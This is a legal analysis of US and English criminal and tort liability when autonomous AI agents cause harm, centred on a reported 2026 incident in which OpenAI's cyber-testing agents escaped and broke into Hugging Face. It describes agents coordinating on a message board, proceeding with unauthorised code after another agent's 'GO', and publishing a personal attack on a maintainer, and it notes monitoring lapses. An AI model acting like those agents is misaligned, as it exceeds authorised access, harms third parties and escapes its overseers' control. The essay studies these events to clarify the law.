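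Alston & Bird point to wilful blindness, a doctrine that lets a court treat someone as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe the fact was highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. OpenAI's staff had warnings, but the company's account suggests that one team failed to pass on what it had seen, and poor communication isn't a deliberate step to avoid learning something. Even if a prosecutor proved wilful blindness, it is a substitute for knowledge, and the prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that it amounts to intentional access.

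### A route through recklessness?

In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggest getting around the problem by relying on the word "recklessly" in section 1030(a)(5)(B). A company that switches off a powerful model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software and leaves it some connection to the outside world might have recklessly disregarded a known risk. They think this could support both a prosecution and a civil claim.

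The argument is flawed because "recklessly" applies only to the damage. The subsection punishes someone who "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorisation and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage", so the access must still be intentional. The other offences follow a similar pattern.

| Offence in § 1030(a) | State of mind about getting in | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|
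| (2) Obtaining information | Intentional access | No damage required |
| (4) Fraud | Knowing access | Intent to defraud |
| (5)(A) Harmful code or commands | Knowingly causing the transmission | Intentional damage |
| (5)(B) Reckless damage | Intentional access | Recklessness |
| (5)(C) Damage and loss | Intentional access | None required |

Section 1030(a)(5)(C) is especially hard to reconcile with the recklessness theory, because it requires intentional access even though it requires no guilty state of mind about the damage. The history of the Act supports the same reading. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in parts of the statute, and the Senate committee said it wanted to exclude access that was "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless". Access that results from a company carelessly letting its agents out seems to fall within that exclusion, although the committee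 was thinking of smaller mistakes.

Cohen and colleagues cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court let a CFAA claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update caused unintended damage. But the carmaker meant to send the update to its customers' cars. Their civil theory has another problem, because section 1030(g), which lets victims sue, excludes claims for the negligent design of software. A victim would do better under ordinary negligence law.

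### The student who wanted to get in

The oldest precedent Cohen and colleagues cite is also the best. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He wanted to show how weak the computers' security was, and he designed the program to use little of each machine's capacity. But he underestimated how fast it would spread, and it crashed computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Dealing with it cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. With a friend's help he sent out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

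Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court disagreed and upheld his conviction. It held that "intentionally" in the version of the Act then in force applied to the access and not to the damage. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

The Morris case shows that a person can be guilty of what a program does after it has left his control. Morris did not choose each computer his program entered, and he was not directing it when the damage happened. A court would find it no harder to convict someone who released an AI agent and told it to get into as many strangers' computers as it could.

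But Morris wanted his program to enter computers that he had no right to use, whereas OpenAI wanted its agents to stay where they were. The court did not require the government to prove that Morris intended the damage, because the government had already proved that he intended the unauthorised access. That intent is missing in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI did want its models to break into computers, but it meant computers that it controlled, and a company that attacks its own machines has authorised the attack.

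### The same gap in Britain

English law reaches the same result under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, by which a person is guilty only if they intend to secure access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that this intent appears to be missing. The law firm sees a possible gap in the law where someone negligently or recklessly releases a system that can cause real damage.

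Section 3 of the Act doesn't fill this gap, although it covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer. It has the same structure as the American subsection. The person must do an unauthorised act, or cause one, and must know at the time that it is unauthorised. Recklessness is enough only for the impairment. In 2015 Parliament added section 3ZA, a more serious offence for acts that cause or risk serious damage to things such as human welfare or national security, and it requires the same knowledge. Legislators in both countries evidently had in mind a hacker who knew he lacked authorisation and was reckless about the damage he caused.

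### Using an agent as an instrument

Existing criminal law works well against a person who gives an AI agent a criminal task. A man who persuades a child to carry stolen jewellery out of a shop is guilty even if the child is innocent. The Model Penal Code holds him responsible for the conduct of an "innocent or irresponsible person" whom he caused to act, provided that he had the state of mind required for the crime. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), similarly punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself. Prosecutors may not even need these rules for an AI agent, because they could treat it as a tool, like a burglar's crowbar, and charge the person who used it as the direct perpetrator.

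In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of the steps in a series of intrusions that targeted about 30 organisations. Nobody suggested that the hackers were less guilty because the software had chosen many of the steps. The premise that a person decided on each act is false here, but the law can instead base guilt on the hackers' choice to commit the crime.

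Guilt is harder to assign when the user's instructions are vague. Alston & Bird suggest that liability may depend on whether the break-in was a foreseeable result of the user's request. But foreseeability is normally a test for negligence, and the CFAA requires more. Andrew, the gym customer, could perhaps have foreseen that his agent would do something improper to move him up the waiting list, but that would not prove he intended it to cancel a stranger's booking. He would have had that intent if he had told the agent to try the same thing on the customer now ahead of him.

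A careful criminal could exploit this by giving an agent a goal that it is likely to pursue by illegal means and never mentioning those means. If a prosecutor can prove that he was counting on the break-in, ordinary criminal law makes him guilty. His search history or messages to friends may show it. Without such evidence, he looks much like Andrew, and the jury can't use the agent's conduct to infer what he wanted.

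### Recklessness and the people nearest the machine

Crimes of recklessness don't require anyone to have intended the harm, so they are the natural fit for careless deployment. They mainly cover cases where people get hurt. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided the following year not to charge Uber. They did charge Rafaela Vasquez, the employee who was supposed to watch the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

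If an AI agent shut down a hospital's systems and a patient died, prosecutors could consider manslaughter on the same basis, without proving that anyone intended to access the hospital's computers. They would have to show that a particular person was aware of a serious risk to life and disregarded it or, in some states, was grossly negligent. Prosecutors would have far fewer options if the agent only stole data. Some state hacking statutes cover reckless disruption, but Arizona's, for example, still requires that the person acted without authority.

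The events of 2026 make recklessness easier to prove in future cases. Mishcon de Reya expects that the next company in OpenAI's position will find it harder to claim it could not have foreseen the result. A developer that has read the reports and runs a similar test without monitoring it will know of the risk, as did the builder who saw the sleeping bag.

A company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests is still far from having knowledge in the legal sense. It may be practically certain that one of them will go wrong without expecting it of any particular run. Only about one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed led to a break-in. The law professor Kenneth Simons discussed this kind of statistical knowledge in 2012. A company that puts up many skyscrapers may be nearly certain that some worker will die, but the law does not treat it as having knowingly killed him. Its guilt depends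 on whether the risk was justified and what it did to reduce it.

### The mind of a company

Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), US federal courts have been able to convict a company of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the employee is junior or disobeyed instructions. But the conviction requires an employee with a guilty mind, and an AI agent doesn't count as such an employee if courts continue to treat programs as instruments.

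Some courts allow prosecutors to add up what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by using several cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals as the law required. The appeals court let the jury treat the bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. This approach suits the OpenAI case better than the ordinary rule because knowledge was spread across several groups. One team had seen the message board in May, the on-call staff had seen suspicious activity in June, and the people who let the tests resume in July lacked the full picture.

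Together, the employees knew only that agents had misused OpenAI's own systems and reached the internet. A court can combine what different employees knew, but it can't derive an intent to enter Hugging Face's computers from employees who had no such intent. The collective approach could therefore help to prove a crime that requires knowledge, or perhaps recklessness, but it would not establish the intent that the CFAA requires.

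The law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposed in 2020 that the law should instead treat software that does a company's thinking as part of the corporate mind, much as it treats employees. The agent's note that the access was "arguably unauthorized" would then be evidence against OpenAI. To adopt this approach, courts would have to depart from the instrument rule. They would also have to decide how to treat the agents that refused, since a company with hundreds of agents could have both known and not known, or both wanted and not wanted, the same thing.

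### When the agents agree

If 700 people had behaved as OpenAI's agents did, prosecutors would probably have charged them with conspiracy. The agents shared discoveries and divided up the work. According to OpenAI, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead after another posted "GO" on the message board.

Conspiracy is an agreement between people to commit a crime. Under federal law, at least two of them must genuinely agree, so a man who plots only with an undercover police officer has not committed conspiracy. Many states instead follow the Model Penal Code and convict a person who believes he is making such an agreement, even if the other side is pretending. A user who plans a fraud with an AI agent might nearly fit that rule, though the Code still refers to agreeing with another person. Neither version applies when both sides are software. This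 matters little in the Hugging Face case because conspiracy would be a charge in addition to the hacking.

Price-fixing is a crime under the Sherman Act only if competitors agree on prices. A shop may legally watch its rival and charge the same. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers using pricing software. The law was easy to apply because the sellers had agreed on how to use the software. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning algorithms in a simulated market could settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating or being instructed to collude. Customers in such a market would pay too much, as they would under a cartel. But if the companies had chosen their software independently and didn't know what it was doing, there would be no agreement to prosecute.

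### Can the law supply the missing intent?

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argued in 2024 that the law should treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions. They would judge the people and companies who use such programs by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care, or else treat these users as intending the foreseeable results of what their programs do. They mainly want to prevent users from lowering the standard of care they owe by replacing a human agent with software.

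This approach is sensible for compensation, and its main examples, defamation and copyright infringement, come from civil law, but it is harder to accept for crimes that carry prison sentences. The Supreme Court has repeatedly read a guilty mind into criminal statutes that don't mention one. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), it reversed a conviction for threats on Facebook that depended only on how a reasonable person would have understood the posts. The CFAA includes the word "intentionally", so a judge who applied an objective standard would be going against its text.

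However, legislatures can create objective crimes, and have done so for some dangerous businesses. John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a national supermarket chain, when inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. He had delegated the cleaning, but in *United States v. Park* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld his conviction under the federal food and drug statute because he had the authority to prevent the violation and failed to do so. Courts have tolerated these crimes partly because the punishments are often light, and Park's fine was $250. A similar law could make the executives of an AI company criminally liable for escaped agents, but no such offence covers hacking at present.

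Gervais and Nay go further than Ayres and Balkin. They regard intent as a legal tool rather than a mental fact that a court discovers, so the law can impute it to whoever should be responsible. This theory works better for contracts than for crimes. Criminal law does sometimes impute intent. If a man shoots at his enemy and hits a bystander, the law transfers his intent to kill from the enemy to the bystander. But he did intend to kill someone, and in the Hugging Face case there is no criminal intent to transfer. If a court imputed intent to OpenAI's engineers, it would be convicting them of wanting something they had tried to prevent.

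Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang are more pessimistic. They argued in 2025 that a person's and an AI agent's contributions can become too entangled to separate, and that legal doctrines that depend on tracing an act to its source then break down. This may well happen when a user works with an agent for weeks and adjusts the plan along the way, but it didn't happen in the Hugging Face intrusion. Investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which showed who had proposed what in far more detail than police could expect from a human gang. They could separate the human contributions from the agents' quite well, and found no one who had asked for the attack.

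### Prosecutors and the White House

On June 2, 2026, about five weeks before the intrusion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally, including by "employing AI agents" to get data for a criminal purpose. The order does not expand the scope of the statute, as Alston & Bird point out, so Cohen and colleagues overstate its effect when they suggest that companies which test agents with reduced safeguards may now face liability that did not exist a few months earlier. The order may make prosecutors more willing to bring a doubtful case, but the judge will still instruct the jury that the access had to be intentional.

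Alston & Bird wrote on July 30 that no court had yet addressed criminal liability under the CFAA for autonomous hacking by AI agents. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. The FBI declined to comment (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). State authorities have acted more visibly, using civil powers. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation under consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*), and California sued in November for public nuisance and unfair competition. Neither theory requires proof that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in.

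A prosecutor who wanted to prove what the staff were thinking would need their messages, test records and minutes. Much of what the public knows about the incident comes from reports that OpenAI commissioned or published. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that OpenAI may have had no duty to disclose it under the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Those laws mainly require reports of death, injury or enormous losses. They also cover a model that deceives its developer, but only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A grand jury can demand documents, but someone must first suspect a crime.

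### Harm without a culprit

Perhaps nobody should be guilty. When lightning burns down a barn, insurance may cover the loss, but nobody has committed a crime. A company can also take proper precautions while doing something dangerous and useful, and still cause harm. Testing whether a model can hack is one way to check whether it is safe to release. If prosecutors charged the engineers whenever a test went wrong, companies might test less or disclose less about the results. Anthropic found its three incidents because it looked for them, and two of the victims hadn't noticed anything.

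The philosopher John Danaher warned in 2016 that when a machine causes serious harm, the law may punish a scapegoat. People want to see someone punished, and if no one deserves it, there is what he called a retribution gap. An on-call engineer who let a test continue on June 27 would be easy to blame because she made an identifiable decision, whereas the decision to run hundreds of powerful agents without proper monitoring was probably spread over many meetings. Danaher also thought that people who dislike retribution might welcome the gap as a chance to move the law towards compensation and prevention. Punishing the AI system itself would satisfy few people and raise other problems.

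This is a good reason to leave true accidents out of the criminal law, but it doesn't cover a developer that sees a serious risk of a break-in and runs the test anyway to save a week. Criminal law punishes that kind of recklessness when someone dies as a result, but mostly doesn't when the result is hacking. That choice assumes that carelessness alone can't cause a large attack, which is false once agents are involved. In 1986, when the Senate committee decided to exclude careless access, a careless person might open the wrong file, but taking over dozens of another company's servers in a weekend required people who meant to do it.

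When a human sends an agent to commit a crime, hacking law therefore has a good substitute for the requirement that a human perform the act. But if a company recklessly lets an agent loose, the requirement of a guilty mind breaks, and nothing replaces it unless somebody is hurt or another offence applies. Judges can't fix this by ordinary interpretation, because they would have to read "intentionally" as "recklessly". A legislature could fix it by creating a narrow offence of recklessly running an agent that breaks into other people's systems. It would be hard to define which precautions are enough, but civil courts have to decide that anyway when a victim sues for negligence.

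## Who pays when an AI agent causes harm despite reasonable care?

Negligence law can make people pay for accidents they cause through carelessness, even if they meant no harm. A driver who glances at his phone and hits a cyclist, for example, has to compensate her. Negligence law therefore covers many AI accidents that criminal law does not. But an AI agent can injure a stranger even when its developer, deployer and user have all been careful, and in that case negligence law does not make any of them pay.

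### What the injured person has to prove

If a company tells its AI agent to remove duplicate customer records and the agent wipes a supplier's database, the supplier may sue in negligence. To win, it must prove that the company owed it a duty of care and breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care, and that the breach caused a kind of loss the law compensates. Foreseeability limits the claim in two ways. Nobody has to guard against a danger that a reasonable person would not have foreseen, and a careless company usually doesn't pay for harm of a quite different kind from the harm it should have guarded against.

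Judges generally tell jurors to ask what a reasonable person would have done. Judge Learned Hand offered a more exact test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. His test requires a precaution when it costs less than the expected loss it prevents, where expected loss is the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss.

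### A precaution that costs too much

Suppose a company runs AI agents that have a 3% chance each year of causing strangers a $10 million loss. Extra monitoring would cut the chance to 1% but cost $300,000 a year. It would reduce the expected annual loss from $300,000 to $100,000. Because that $200,000 saving is less than its cost, the company is not negligent if it skips the monitoring. If the loss happens, the strangers bear all of it, and their losses average $300,000 a year.

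Under strict liability, the company would pay for the loss however careful it had been.

| Yearly cost of the monitoring | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | The company skips it, and strangers bear $300,000 a year on average | The company skips it and bears the $300,000 itself |
| $150,000 | The company buys it, and strangers bear the remaining $100,000 | The company buys it and bears the remaining $100,000 itself |

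Strict liability would not persuade the company to buy the $300,000 monitoring, because paying for the occasional accident is still cheaper. But it could change whether the company runs the agents at all. If the agents earn $250,000 a year before compensation, the company profits under negligence law but loses $50,000 a year under strict liability, so it would stop using them or look for a safer method.

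Stopping would be a good result only if the $250,000 were the agents' full value. Herbosch sees few problems distinctive to AI, but one is that some systems benefit people who never pay for them. A developer that paid for all the harm but collected only part of the benefit might abandon a system worth having. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) considers such fears overstated and compares AI developers to polluters, who should pay for their pollution even when they make something useful.

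Weil also points out that courts examine only some of a defendant's choices in a negligence case. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He expects courts likewise to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system at all. Strict liability would give the company a reason to consider whether to build the system, without requiring a judge to review that decision.

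Neither rule works well against a company that can't pay. If the company in the example had only $4 million, an accident would cost it at most $4 million, an average of $120,000 a year, so even the $150,000 monitoring would no longer be worth buying. Compulsory insurance could help, but it would take legislation.

### Did anyone have to foresee the particular act?

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held that he could recover damages because a burn was a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there, even though the explosion was not. American courts similarly ask whether the harm came from the kind of risk that made the conduct careless.

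This approach suits AI agents fairly well. A developer that knows its agents sometimes break into other people's systems does not have to predict which password they will steal. Herbosch argues that the type of output from existing systems is generally foreseeable, and that writers who deny this credit AI with abilities it doesn't have. But he limits his argument to systems that perform specific tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had far wider abilities and exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

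Even so, a break-in was a foreseeable type of harm for a company that was testing how well its models could hack. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Foreseeability is harder to prove against an ordinary user. Everyone knows that an AI agent might do something harmful, but if that were enough, every harm would count as foreseeable. A court needs the risk described narrowly enough to suggest a precaution, for example that the agent may spend money without asking. AI agents therefore strain the premise that people can foresee the harm they should prevent, but each published incident makes foreseeability easier to prove.

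### Proof without looking inside the model

Anat Lior's example of a self-driving car that runs a red light relies on a rule of evidence from *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He couldn't show what had gone wrong inside, but barrels don't usually fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless, so a jury could infer negligence from the accident.

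The inference from an accident to carelessness is weaker for many AI agents. Herbosch stresses that errors are unavoidable if people use an AI system often enough, and that each further gain in accuracy costs drastically more. If a careful developer's agent will sometimes make a bad mistake, one such mistake is poor evidence of carelessness. The injured person will usually have to show what people at the company did before the accident, such as skipping tests or ignoring warnings, using records that can be read without understanding a neural network.

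Causation can be a bigger obstacle. In the example, monitoring would have prevented two of every three losses, so a claimant could show that it would more likely than not have prevented this one. But suppose a $50,000 alarm would have cut the yearly chance of a loss from 3% to 2%. The alarm would save $100,000 in expected losses, so a company that went without it would be negligent. But it would have prevented only one loss in three, so a claimant with no other evidence would fail to prove causation.

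Some courts have dealt with this problem in medical cases, which Herbosch treats as a precedent for AI. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis had allegedly reduced a cancer patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. The Supreme Court of Washington let the claim proceed although he would probably have died anyway. If a court awarded damages for the lost chance in the alarm case, the strangers would get a third of their loss, about $3.3 million. But most courts that accept this approach limit it to medical cases.

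Records of the particular incident may be better evidence than average rates. OpenAI's own estimate that its monitoring software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the intrusion is useful to anyone trying to prove causation. *Acting with AI* proposes that if a company controlled an agent's logs and did not keep them, a court should either infer that the logs would have hurt the company's case or require the company to prove that it was not at fault. Courts already draw such inferences against people who destroy evidence. Opacity makes negligence harder to prove, but it does not make the premise of negligence law false.

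### When the only loss is money

A less familiar limit on negligence claims concerns purely financial loss. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut a power cable and stopped work at a factory. The owner recovered for the metal spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on it, but not for the profit on four more melts the factory could have completed if the power had stayed on. The profit on those melts was a purely financial loss because it did not result from any damage to the owner's property.

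US courts follow a similar rule, with many exceptions. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied it to reject claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. The judges worried that claims for financial loss could spread without any clear limit. People can often protect themselves against such losses through contracts or insurance. French law has no such general bar, so a claimant can recover a purely financial loss if she proves fault, causation and a loss that is certain.

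The rule matters more for AI agents because most of them work with accounts, files and messages, not cars or machinery. Herbosch notes that only a small fraction of AI applications involve physical harm. An agent that sells a stranger's shares at the wrong price injures no one and damages no property. Hugging Face might be able to argue that the intruders damaged its computer systems, but courts disagree about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property. The cost of investigating the intrusion and changing passwords looks even more like a financial loss.

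Some claimants can avoid the rule. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court let employees sue their employer for negligence after criminals stole their data and used it to file false tax returns. The employer had a duty to protect the data because it had required the employees to provide it. A stranger has no such relationship with a company whose AI agent gets onto her computer.

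The rule was easier to defend before AI agents. A typical claimant, like the factory owner or the Los Angeles businesses, had lost money as a side effect of someone else's accident. A stranger who emptied a person's bank account had almost always done it deliberately, so the victim could sue for an intentional tort rather than negligence. An AI agent can empty the account without anyone intending it.

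### Torts that need someone who meant it

An intentional tort requires a person who wanted a result or knew it was practically certain to follow, but it doesn't always require a bad motive. A man who takes someone else's coat from a restaurant, believing it is his, still commits conversion (treating another person's goods as one's own) because he meant to take that coat. But if his AI agent orders a courier to collect the coat while he is asleep, he did not intend to take it.

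For some harms, negligence is a good substitute for claims that require intent. Someone injured by a robot can sue for carelessness instead of battery. Defamation is similar, because a private person generally needs to prove only that the publisher was careless about the truth. *Acting with AI* describes a software maintainer who reported in February 2026 that an AI coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had given it broad freedom to blog and had not read the post. If the post contained false statements of fact, the maintainer could argue that the operator was careless to let the agent publish without review, even if the operator had nothing against him.

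Fraud that causes only financial loss is different. Weil imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this so well that a careful user would neither notice nor prevent it. A human who did this would be liable for fraud, but the user did not intend fraud and was not careless. To recover from the developer, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that it should have taken and that would have prevented the theft. Even then, their claim might fail because their loss is purely financial.

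Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to close this gap. The developer would be liable if victims proved that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any business that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. If a jury would infer from the conduct that a human had meant to deceive, it could presume the same about the AI system, though the developer could try to rebut the presumption. Courts could not easily do this under current law, which treats software as an instrument with no state of mind.

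### Is there really nobody to sue?

Weil warns that "no one could be liable under current law." This is true when everyone took reasonable care, and often when somebody was careless but a stranger lost only money. But negligence law covers physical harm whenever a careless developer, deployer or user causes it, and there was plenty of evidence of carelessness at OpenAI.

Herbosch could reply that the same losses go uncompensated when ordinary products cause them. A careful driver can hit a pedestrian, and in most of the United States the pedestrian cannot recover damages from the driver. Negligence law has never compensated every victim. In Herbosch's view, AI largely resembles traditional products, so tort law needs targeted refinements rather than a new system.

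But the comparison leaves out the human worker whom the agent replaces. An employee who sent phishing emails to build his employer's business would be liable for fraud, and the employer might be too. If software does the same job, neither claim is available, so a business can shift part of the cost of its mistakes to strangers by automating the work. Unlike customers, those strangers can't take their business elsewhere. Negligence law's assumption that a person could have taken care at some earlier point still holds, but the intentional torts assume that a person acted with intent, and that assumption fails when software does the work. When the loss is purely financial, US law usually provides no substitute for the missing intentional tort claim.

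Courts could try to fill the gap by imposing strict liability themselves, as they do for people who use explosives. Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to do this to AI makers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. The Restatement (Third) of Torts supports his prediction, because it reserves such liability for activities that are not in common use and that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Shopping and coding agents are in common use and mostly threaten people's money and data. Tests of powerful hacking models without safeguards are a better candidate for strict liability, because few companies run them and a successful attack on a hospital could kill people.

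Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks that this is a higher bar while norms for AI safety are still emerging, but that negligence law can push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security. A company can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors were equally lax. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for failing to carry working radios that could have warned them of a storm, although few tugs had them. Better norms wouldn't settle whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties, a question that Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, raises in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*.

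### Dividing the bill between user and developer

Even when someone was at fault, a court may have to divide the loss among several defendants. Existing comparative fault rules let it reduce or divide damages according to each party's share of the blame. *Acting with AI* agrees with Lior that developers can foresee misbehaviour as a general class, but argues that this shows only that somebody should have taken care, not who should pay or how much. It sorts people's interactions with AI into pure tool use, collaborative planning and autonomous drift, and matches each with an existing doctrine.

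| Type of interaction | Closest existing doctrine | Who would usually pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use: the user directs each step | Product defects and failure to warn | The user for misuse, the maker for a defect |
| Collaborative planning: the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means | The rules on independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the means |
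| Collaborative planning: the agent advises and the user acts | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The user if the system made its uncertainty clear, the developer if it did not |
| Autonomous drift: the agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it | An employee's "frolic", a departure from the job for which the employer is not liable | The developer, under product liability |

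A court would use the logs to classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident. It would check whether a person had set a goal, whether a chain of recorded steps connected that goal to the harm, and whether the agent had stayed within its permissions. It would also check whether the agent had taken a high-risk action, such as one that was irreversible or affected a third party, without asking for confirmation.

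In one of the paper's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay that, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, so this was collaborative planning. Under the paper's approach, the question would be why the software allowed such a large commitment without a spending cap or a confirmation.

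This reading of the evidence is sensible, but the analogies are weaker than they look. Nobody can sue software as they could a human contractor or employee, so under the paper's approach the claim has to be against the developer. The rule on financial loss would also be an obstacle to a negligence claim for Heyneman's 4,000 euros. In cases of drift, the developer pays only if the law treats the agent as a defective product.

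### California's ban on one defence

California's AB 316 added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for harm. A defendant may still contest causation and foreseeability, raise other defences, and show that somebody else was at fault.

The section is therefore less powerful than it sounds. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no example of a defendant successfully using the autonomy defence, and cited Air Canada's failed attempt. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The committee replied that defendants could still present relevant evidence and plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims.

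Section 1714.46 doesn't prevent the company in the worked example from arguing that the extra monitoring was not worth its price, because that argument doesn't depend on its agents having acted on their own. The section also doesn't remove the need to prove a required state of mind. If a tort requires intent, a plaintiff still has to prove that somebody had it.

### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, relied on the section when it sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation over the Hugging Face intrusion on September 29, 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the case, in San Francisco Superior Court, appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

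LASST accuses OpenAI of violating section 502 of the California Penal Code, the state's main anti-hacking law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to access them, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for malicious code. Section 502 lets a computer's owner sue for losses, but Hugging Face has not joined the case. LASST therefore sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets some other plaintiffs ask a court to stop an unlawful or unfair business practice.

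To use that law, LASST has to show that it lost money or property. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. This may be enough, because California's Supreme Court ruled in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can sue if it diverted staff time to respond to a threat to its mission, as long as the work was not preparation for the lawsuit.

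The word "knowingly" is a bigger problem. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges both that the agents knew they had no permission and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The first allegation helps LASST only if a court attributes an agent's reasoning to the company, which the instrument rule does not do. The second would be hard to prove, as it would be for a prosecutor, because the public evidence suggests that staff did not know about the intrusion while it was happening. Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it does not establish what OpenAI knew.

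LASST also argues that OpenAI acts unfairly by making outsiders bear the cost of its unsafe decisions. A court might accept this theory, which is close to Weil's economic argument, without finding that anyone knowingly hacked a computer. But the Unfair Competition Law doesn't provide damages to private plaintiffs, and LASST instead seeks an injunction and attorneys' fees. Part of the proposed injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, which might not cover another accidental escape. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

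### California v. OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the same two defendants in the same court on November 16. The state's claims don't require a knowing break-in, so its case is easier to prove than LASST's.

The first claim is for public nuisance, which in California means a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right that affects a considerable number of people. Traditional examples include polluted rivers and blocked roads. Hugging Face is one company, so the state has to show a wider danger. In its complaint, the state describes other intrusions and argues that any product or service relying on a computer system or the internet could be at risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that some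 agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld an order for paint companies to pay for removing lead paint from older homes, because the companies had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply nuisance law to a company's marketing of opioids. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards brings his case closer to the lead paint decision, though OpenAI was testing them and not selling anything to the people it put at risk.

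The second claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled users and the public about its safeguards. The state can win by showing that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people, without proving that any customer believed them or lost money. This claim is about what OpenAI's people wrote, so the autonomy of its agents hardly matters.

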